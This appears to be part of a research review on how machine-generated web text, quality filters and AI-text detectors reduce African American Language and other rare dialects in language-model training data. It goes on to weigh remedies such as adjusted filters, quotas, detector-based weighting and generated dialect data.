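Detectors also make more mistakes on some kinds of human writing. Among pages from before 2022, when almost every flag was a false alarm, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A developer who used it at this setting to delete generated text would keep human-written bilingual pages at about three quarters of the rate for English-only ones. In a study by He and colleagues, Binoculars, a detector that flags text a language model can easily predict, misclassified a site that hosts the Bible, probably because models memorise scripture. It might make the same error on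 well-known song lyrics, which make up part of the AAL in web corpora, but these studies did not test dialect.

Generated text is most common on sites where one might expect informal writing. About four fifths of the growth since 2021 came from sites that few well-connected sites link to, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. In the least connected group, 27.5% of pages contained generated or edited text, compared with 11.6% in the best connected.

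Much of it could also pass developers' filters. He and colleagues examined only pages that met the rules of Dolma's quality filter, and each site they counted had at least 15 such pages.

These estimates suggest a more realistic share of fresh human text for the earlier AAL calculation. Suppose a developer builds each training set from new web text, of which 35% is generated. If the filter and the models behave as before, AAL settles at about 55% of its share of human text, compared with 68% if all the text were human. At present levels of generated text, then, most of the loss would come from filtering human writing. The 35% also includes pages that people wrote with a model's help, so generated text could contribute even less.

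### Pages that a model has rewritten

Developers also add generated text to training sets on purpose, for example by having a model rephrase existing pages in cleaner prose. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, rephrasing accounted for most of the benefit of generated text.

Rewriting could remove dialect without deleting any documents. Suppose an AAL speaker posts "My brakes be squealing when it's cold, and they new." A model might turn this into "My brakes often squeal in cold weather, even though they are new." The new version keeps the facts, including that the squealing is habitual, but loses the habitual "be" and the dropped "are". An audit that counted documents would report a relative retention of 1 even though no AAL was left.

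A model learns more about cars when the post is rewritten than when a filter discards it, but the dialect is lost either way.

A developer could keep the originals and add the rewritten versions. If every page in the corpus gains four rewrites, all in White Mainstream English (WME), AAL's share falls to a fifth of its original level. A dialect that started at 0.07% of documents would end up at 0.014%.

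A page may also go through several rewrites, for example if its author tidies it with a chatbot before a developer rephrases it for training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models rephrase their own output 50 times. They gave four models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, the first sentences of book summaries, film scripts and news articles.

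When a model always chose the most probable next token, it usually fell into a short loop within a few rounds. Llama changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The word "we" did not reappear in the six published rounds. Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and whether diversity rose or fell depended on the settings and the starting sentence.

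More variety would not necessarily help a dialect, since a model could produce 50 different paraphrases and write all of them in WME. If a model keeps a dialect form 70% of the time when it rewrites a sentence, and never adds one, the form has a 34% chance of surviving three rewrites. The 70% is an assumption, because Geng and colleagues did not measure dialect. Researchers could measure the actual rate without training a model, by having an existing one rewrite AAL posts with the prompts developers use and asking AAL speakers which features remain.

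### What models produce

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared three models with human speakers. Their human text came from 272 transcribed interviews with AAL speakers and about 110,000 tweets from 2013 that a classifier had linked to AAL. They had each model generate 1,000 interviews and a large collection of tweets, then used a program to count seven grammatical features. The table shows how often four of these features occurred per 10,000 sentences. "Done" refers to the use in "I done lost my wallet", where WME has "I have lost my wallet".

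| Feature | Human | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be", interviews | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| "Ain't", interviews | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |
| Multiple negatives, interviews | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| Multiple negatives, tweets | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
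| "Done", interviews | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| "Done", tweets | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |

In the interviews, all three models used habitual "be" less than half as often as speakers did. In the tweets, GPT-4o mini used it twice as often as people did, and Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often. The models often underuse dialect features, but not always, and some of the overuse looks like caricature.

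The prompts may explain part of this pattern. Dunlap and McCoy asked for African American Vernacular English by name in the tweet prompts, but the interview prompts only told the model to speak naturally as an African American man or woman from a particular city. GPT-4o mini often used "ain't" in the tweets but almost never in the interviews. It had evidently learned the form but rarely produced it without a clear instruction, as one would expect if AAL is a small, separate mode.

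The models also used the features in different contexts from the human speakers. Of the common grammatical subjects in the human interviews, "everybody" was the most likely to appear with habitual "be", but no model produced that combination in its interviews. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and found frequent stories of absent fathers, poverty and neighbourhood violence, with many phrases repeated across stories.

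The counts of habitual "be" are less certain than the detection program's 99% accuracy suggests. That accuracy was measured on about 500 hand-labelled sentences. At the human rate, 500 interview sentences would contain only one or two examples, so a program that never found any would score just as well.

The human rates for interviews and tweets may also have been swapped. Dunlap and McCoy drew ten small samples from the interviews to check that human usage was stable. If the figures for these samples are per hundred sentences, they match the human rates reported for tweets better than those reported for interviews. Correcting the swap would make the models' shortfall in habitual "be" in the interviews larger, so the finding that they underuse it there would stand.

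Models may also switch to standard English when users write in another variety. Dunlap and McCoy describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers of various dialects asked GPT models questions. The models answered by default in standard American English.

### Are people starting to write alike?

If people adopt the style of the models they use, even new human text could contain less dialect. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that this is happening. They cite earlier research, led by Sourati, that found writing styles becoming less varied on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals. They also cite Alvero and others, who found that generated college essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each group. Holliday and Reed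 found that some people soften their accents when they talk to voice assistants.

The essay study describes what models write, while a fall in variety on Reddit could come from generated posts, from people changing how they write, or from both. To show that people are writing more alike, researchers would need text that they know people wrote without a model.

The same problem affects counts of words that models favour. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled in frequency on dated web pages between early 2023 and 2026. Most of the increase came in the first year, with little change since 2024. Em dashes became more common mainly after 2024. Machine-written pages alone could explain either trend.

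Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web as a whole is becoming more uniform. Pages that their detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. In months with more AI text, the average page was also closer in meaning to other pages. The correlation for writing style was weaker, at 0.24, and not statistically significant. With only 33 months of data, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It would almost certainly have missed the loss of a dialect. If one page in a thousand is in AAL, only about 0.2% of page pairs include one, so removing those pages would hardly change the average similarity.

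Platzgummer and colleagues think it is unclear how language models will affect variation within a language. More people accept a standard language as the "best" form than use it, so models might reinforce the most common forms, even if these differ from the official standard.

Generated text could have a larger effect on small languages because they have so little text. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) cites research by Huang and others that found a growing amount of AI-generated content on Wikipedia. About 520 machine-translated articles of 300 words each would contain as many words as the largest Bavarian resource in OPUS. If the translations were poor, a model trained equally on both collections would learn half of its Bavarian from another model's poor translations. The same number of articles would make no noticeable difference to a model's English.

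### What successive models would have to show

A model trained only on human text would probably also default to standard English. Dialect is scarce in web corpora, and Platzgummer and colleagues note that developers often exclude non-standard varieties on purpose. They add that tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes, tend to break unfamiliar dialect spellings into small, meaningless fragments, making the words harder to learn.

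Later training adds to the effect. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, makes its style less varied. Dunlap and McCoy suggest that training against "improper" language may suppress legitimate grammar. Some developers may also be following their users' wishes, since African American participants in one study preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English.

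The timing also counts against recursive training as the main cause. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7% of .com pages contained model-generated or model-edited text in early 2024, and the developers of the three models that Dunlap and McCoy tested had probably collected most of their data before then. Even if none of those pages contained any AAL, they would have reduced its share of .com text by only 7%, while in the interviews the models used habitual "be" 54% to 84% less often than speakers did. However, the developers may have deliberately trained the models on generated text, which web estimates would not reveal.

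To detect a loss across generations, researchers would need to give successive models the same test and see whether each produced less of the dialect than the one before. They would have to test the dialect directly rather than rely on general scores, since Proskurina and colleagues found that a gender gap could widen before general scores fell. Ideally, they would sample from the models before instruction tuning, at a temperature of 1, so that changes in later training or decoding are not mistaken for changes in what the models learned from their corpora.

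Researchers would also need large samples. If a model used habitual "be" at the human interview rate and its successor used it 10% less, distinguishing the drop from chance would take about 250,000 sentences from each. The interviews that Dunlap and McCoy generated contained between 53,000 and 98,000 sentences per model.

Even a steady decline would not identify the cause, because developers change their filters, sources and training methods from one model to the next. Larger models may also learn rare grammar better, which could hide a loss in the data. In a stronger test, researchers would train models of the same design on equal amounts of web text from different years, with the same filter. If AAL declined in the models trained on later text, and recovered when the researchers removed the generated pages, recursive training would be the likely cause. They would have to remove those pages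 without discarding human-written AAL, so they would first need to know how often their detector flags such writing as machine-generated.

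## What can keep rare varieties in the data?

Developers can protect a rare variety at several stages, from filtering web pages to calculating what a model learns from each word. Filters matter most, because later steps can't restore human writing that the filters removed. Researchers have tested most of the other remedies on pictures, Wikipedia articles or national varieties of English, so those remedies' effect on African American Language (AAL) is uncertain.

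### Fairer filters

In the earlier bell-curve example, where AAL documents scored half a standard deviation lower on average, a filter that kept half of all documents kept only 31% of those in AAL. If the developer lowered the cutoff by half a standard deviation for AAL alone, the filter would keep half of the AAL documents too, and AAL's relative retention, *k*, would be 1.

To do this, the developer has to know which documents are in AAL. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are in AAL, and a classifier recognises 600 of them but also mislabels about 2,000 other documents as AAL. If the mislabelled documents score like ordinary English, the lower cutoff admits about 115 more AAL documents and 380 more mislabelled ones. The 400 AAL documents that the classifier missed still have to meet the stricter cutoff, so *k* rises only from 0.62 to 0.85. Such errors are realistic, given the usual classifier's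 record on C4.

A developer can set a separate cutoff for each kind of source without labelling dialects. In the earlier genre example, where the filter favoured articles and all of the AAL was in lyrics and forum posts, *k* was about 0.05. If the developer kept the best-scoring 10.25% of each group, the corpus would be the same size and *k* would be 1. But lyrics and forum posts would make up half of the corpus instead of about 2%, which few developers would want. Separate cutoffs also wouldn't help if the filter scored AAL forum posts below mainstream ones.

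Developers can also add dialect to the reference collection that defines good writing. In a simple classifier, a phrase's weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the reference collection to its frequency on the web. If "he be" appears once per million words in the reference collection and four times per million on the web, its weight is about −1.4. If AAL transcripts contain the phrase 300 times per million words, adding 2.4 million words of them to a 240-million-word reference collection would bring the weight close to zero.

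Adding a fairly small amount of dialect could therefore remove the filter's penalty on a phrase, although short, personal posts might still score poorly for other reasons. But if the added text were lyrics or corporate imitations of dialect, the filter would learn to favour those.

Before releasing a corpus, a developer could measure *k* on a large sample of documents that AAL speakers have checked. If a filter keeps 10% of all documents and 5% of those in AAL, *k* is 0.5. With 400 checked documents, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 by chance. Reducing the error to 0.1 either way would take about 1,800. At the rates that annotators found in C4, people might have to read 4,000 to 8,000 automatically labelled texts to find that many in AAL.

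An audit should count grammatical features as well as documents. Deas and colleagues did this for C4's blocklist using CGEdit, a program that detects 17 features of AAL, and found that the blocklist made all 17 less frequent. They included documents that the dialect classifier gave only a 30% probability of being AAL, to catch features in text that was mostly White Mainstream English (WME). CGEdit is reliable for trends in large collections but not for single texts, so it suits an audit better than a filter.

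### Quotas and extra weight

Upweighting means showing a model some documents more often than others. In the earlier calculation with C4's blocklist and half human text, AAL would keep the share it has in human text if the developer showed the surviving AAL documents about 1.6 times as often. But models would have written 44% of that AAL, so its quality could decline without its share changing.

To raise AAL from 0.07% of a corpus to 1%, a developer would have to show the model each AAL document about 14 times. LeBrun and colleagues found that models learn repeated sentences best, so this much repetition might teach a model particular posts and lyrics better than it teaches the dialect's grammar.

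Wyllie and colleagues tested quotas over several generations of image models. The quotas simulate one small part of algorithmic reparation, a framework that Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Under this framework, systems should redress past discrimination, even if this means distributing benefits unevenly, and should be abandoned where automation is inappropriate. Wyllie and colleagues' program gathers more examples than a training batch needs, usually 25% more, and labels each one by group and by the category a classifier has to predict. It then tries to fill an equal quota for each combination of group and category. If it runs out of examples for one, it fills the remaining places at random.

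In chains of classifiers, each trained on the previous one's labels, quotas narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets. On one of the three, a set of coloured digits, one measure of fairness worsened after the fifteenth generation while another kept improving. When the image generators also formed a chain, applying quotas to the generators kept the groups better balanced than applying them to the classifiers. But the groups remained unequal on CelebA, where the minority had disappeared without quotas.

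Quotas did not improve fairness on FairFace, where the first generator produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that reparation may have to begin when people collect the data. They also warn that quotas could make a small group collapse sooner, because the program repeatedly selects the same scarce examples and passes them through more generations.

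This problem would be worse for dialect. If 0.1% of documents are in AAL, a pool of 1,250 would contain about one, and a program would have to search about 10,000 to fill a quota of ten. Someone would also have to choose the quota. Wyllie and colleagues used equal shares for convenience and did not claim they were the fairest.

### Combining several partial references

Keeping only the generated data that resembles an incomplete reference dataset can remove whatever the reference lacks. Qiao and colleagues propose that several organisations judge the same candidates without sharing their raw data. Their method uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the points of one dataset would have to move to match another. A candidate scores badly if removing it would bring the generated data closer to the reference.

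In one version, the organisations jointly compute a single reference, called a barycenter, that is as close as possible to all of their datasets. In the other, each organisation has its own target and scores every candidate. The program adds up these scores with diminishing returns, for example with the formula ln(1 + *z*), where *z* is an organisation's running total. Raising a total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the overall score, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.1. The program therefore favours candidates that score well with organisations whose totals are still low.

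Qiao and colleagues tested both versions on the three unevenly divided image datasets described earlier. The table shows the recall of both versions, random choice and CenterMatch after ten rounds.

| Dataset | Random choice | CenterMatch | Single shared reference | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| STL-10 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| CelebA | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

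Both versions preserved more variety than random choice on every dataset. Separate targets also produced better pictures than the single reference, especially when the organisations' data differed sharply, possibly because a single reference can fall between the datasets. For example, the barycenter of two bell curves centred on 0 and 10 is a bell curve centred on 5, where neither dataset may have any points. A single reference built from WME and AAL could likewise favour a mixture of the two that nobody writes.

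Qiao and colleagues caution that a majority of the participants could bias the shared reference. They did not test shared references in their experiment with news summaries. For dialect, the result would also depend on how the program measures distance between texts. If it compared only meaning, it would treat "he be driving" as very close to "he often drives" and might not detect when one replaced the other.

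### Finding machine-written text

Since fresh human text protects against collapse, developers could try giving it more weight. Wyllie and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from archives to record where data came from, but a developer who scrapes the web often has to guess the source.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate the probability *q* that a model wrote a document. They then sampled training documents with weights proportional to (1 − *q*)^*c*, so a larger *c* favours human-looking text more strongly. No document could appear more than ten times.

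They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over nine further generations on mixtures of Wikipedia text and model output. The models became worse at predicting human text unless they were trained with the weights. When the mixture was half human, the weights lowered GPT-2's final perplexity by 26% with unrestricted sampling, and by 1.5% to 4.5% in the three other tests. The weighted models even did better than models trained on the human text alone, but their larger training sets may explain part of the gain.

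The detector classified about 95% of texts correctly when they came from familiar sources, and 86% when both the subject areas and the model were new to it. If it were also less accurate on an unfamiliar dialect, the weights would act like a biased quality filter. For example, if it gave a human post in AAL a *q* of 0.5 and a similar post in WME a *q* of 0.1, the AAL post would be 56% as likely to be drawn as the WME post with *c* at 1, and 31% as likely with *c* at 2. The experiments used Wikipedia, so they don't show how often this would happen.

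The errors probably depend on the kind of detector. Binoculars, which flags predictable text, could mistake second-language writing for machine output if the writer uses common words and simple sentences. It might flag AAL less often because models often predict AAL poorly. A classifier trained on examples, such as Open Pangram, could flag human writing that differs from those examples, as it may have done with bilingual pages. Developers would need to measure these false alarms separately for AAL and second-language writing.

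Developers who generate their own training text know its origin and can change how they generate it. Drayson and colleagues compared several generation settings in chains where every continuation came from a model. With unrestricted sampling, SmolLM2's perplexity on human text rose from 13.4 to 14.8 over nine generations, but it rose to 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9. For GPT-2, unrestricted sampling was the worst of the random methods, and the output became varied but incoherent. Allowing unlikely words may therefore protect rare forms only if the model's unlikely words are mostly good English.

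### Ignoring what the model already expects

*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to reduce the influence of generated text without identifying it. The paper reports that a model is more confident about the words in text it generated than about those in unfamiliar text. In ordinary training, the penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The method, Truncated Cross-Entropy, sets the penalty to zero when *p* is above a threshold such as 0.9, so the model learns only from tokens it predicted less confidently.

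In a context where "is" comes next 99% of the time and "be" 1%, further examples of "is" have no effect once the model gives it a probability above 0.9, but every "be" still lowers that probability. If nothing else affected these probabilities, the model would settle at about 90% "is" and 10% "be", ten times the true rate for "be". The method might therefore preserve a fading form but make the model overuse it, and it would make spelling mistakes more common in the same way. In a simulation with a bell curve, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, while one of 0.80 could make the variance grow out of control.

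The researchers also trained versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data and they added a new batch of human text. With Wikipedia text, Llama's final average on three benchmarks was 61.1%, compared with 59.4% under ordinary training. Gemma's was 61.5%, compared with 60.6%. The new method also delayed a decline in factual recall. According to the paper's abstract, models tolerated 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse, but its conclusion gives 1.7 times.

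These gains are modest, and the tests do not measure dialect. Token frequencies in the generated text also stayed closer to those of the original, which is more relevant to rare forms. But token counts could still fail to show the loss of habitual "be".

### Generating dialect deliberately

Where dialect text is scarce, developers can have a model produce more. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) generated about 400,000 conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Irish. They had language models change the vocabulary, spelling and grammar of conversations in standard American English. The models tended to revert to standard grammar even when told not to, so the researchers applied the grammar rules one at a time.

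The grammar rules came from eWAVE, a database of 235 features in 77 varieties of English. Native-speaker linguists revised the rules because applying them directly produced exaggerated and often old-fashioned text. Trans-EnV, an earlier system built on the same database, used "thou" in its Irish English. Native speakers preferred the new conversations to Trans-EnV's in 98.8% of comparisons.

Oh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on their generated conversations and tested it on real texts from the International Corpus of English. It identified the right variety 58.3% of the time, up from 38.9%. Training on generated dialect can therefore help a model recognize real dialect. But the test did not measure whether the model could write a variety as its speakers do, and the nine varieties did not include AAL.

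The method could also create a new caricature. The linguists rated how common each feature was, and the rule for a feature rated 3 out of 4 had a 60% chance of being selected for each conversation. Suppose speakers use habitual "be" in 10% of the places where their grammar allows it. If a model used it at every opportunity in 60% of conversations, it would appear about six times as often as in real speech. Readers could still prefer that text to a worse imitation, so researchers would have to compare the features' frequencies with those in transcripts of real speech, and repeat the check after each new generation of models.

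Generated conversations also can't replace everything people write. These began in standard American English, so they keep its topics and ways of developing a conversation even where the grammar changes.

### What speakers want

A chatbot can be trained on more dialect without using more of it in its answers. *Finding a Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) found that African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in WME. For other varieties, the linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues thought models should avoid up to 90% of eWAVE's grammatical features, depending on the variety, including some that speakers use constantly.

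Native speakers of six varieties then compared two kinds of answers. The more restrained kind contained only the features that linguists considered suitable for a model, while the other contained the features of users' own speech. Speakers preferred the restrained answers in 81% of pairs and the others in 4%, and had no preference in the rest. They preferred the restrained answers in 99% of the Irish comparisons but only 53% of the Indian ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that one policy suits every community.

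A model still has to understand people who write in dialect. Oh and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that receives an order for red pants. A British customer would probably mean underwear, while an American would mean trousers. Similarly, a model that confuses "he be driving" with "he is driving" could give an AAL speaker a wrong answer in perfect WME. To avoid that mistake, it needs to learn from AAL even if it never writes any.

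This makes recursive training harder to manage. If chatbots answer only in WME, their text adds no AAL to the web. In the earlier calculation, where humans wrote half the text, AAL would then settle at 50% of its original share without a filter and 34% with C4's blocklist, compared with 83% and 47% when models reproduced 80% of AAL's share. The more developers follow the preference for WME answers, the more AAL's survival in training data depends on human writing.

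Collecting more of that writing raises questions of consent and privacy, as Deas and colleagues warn. Interviews and personal posts may contain names or family stories, and training on a small collection many times could make a model more likely to reproduce them word for word. Asking a few speakers to decide for everyone would not resolve which texts to include, because the three native speakers who judged texts from C4 often disagreed about which were appropriate.

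Some remedies need less access to private text than others. Qiao and colleagues propose a method that would let a community organisation contribute to a shared reference without handing over its documents, although a formal guarantee of privacy would require adding random noise. An audit could reveal even less, because the organisation could run a developer's filter on its own computers and send back only the percentage of documents that passed.
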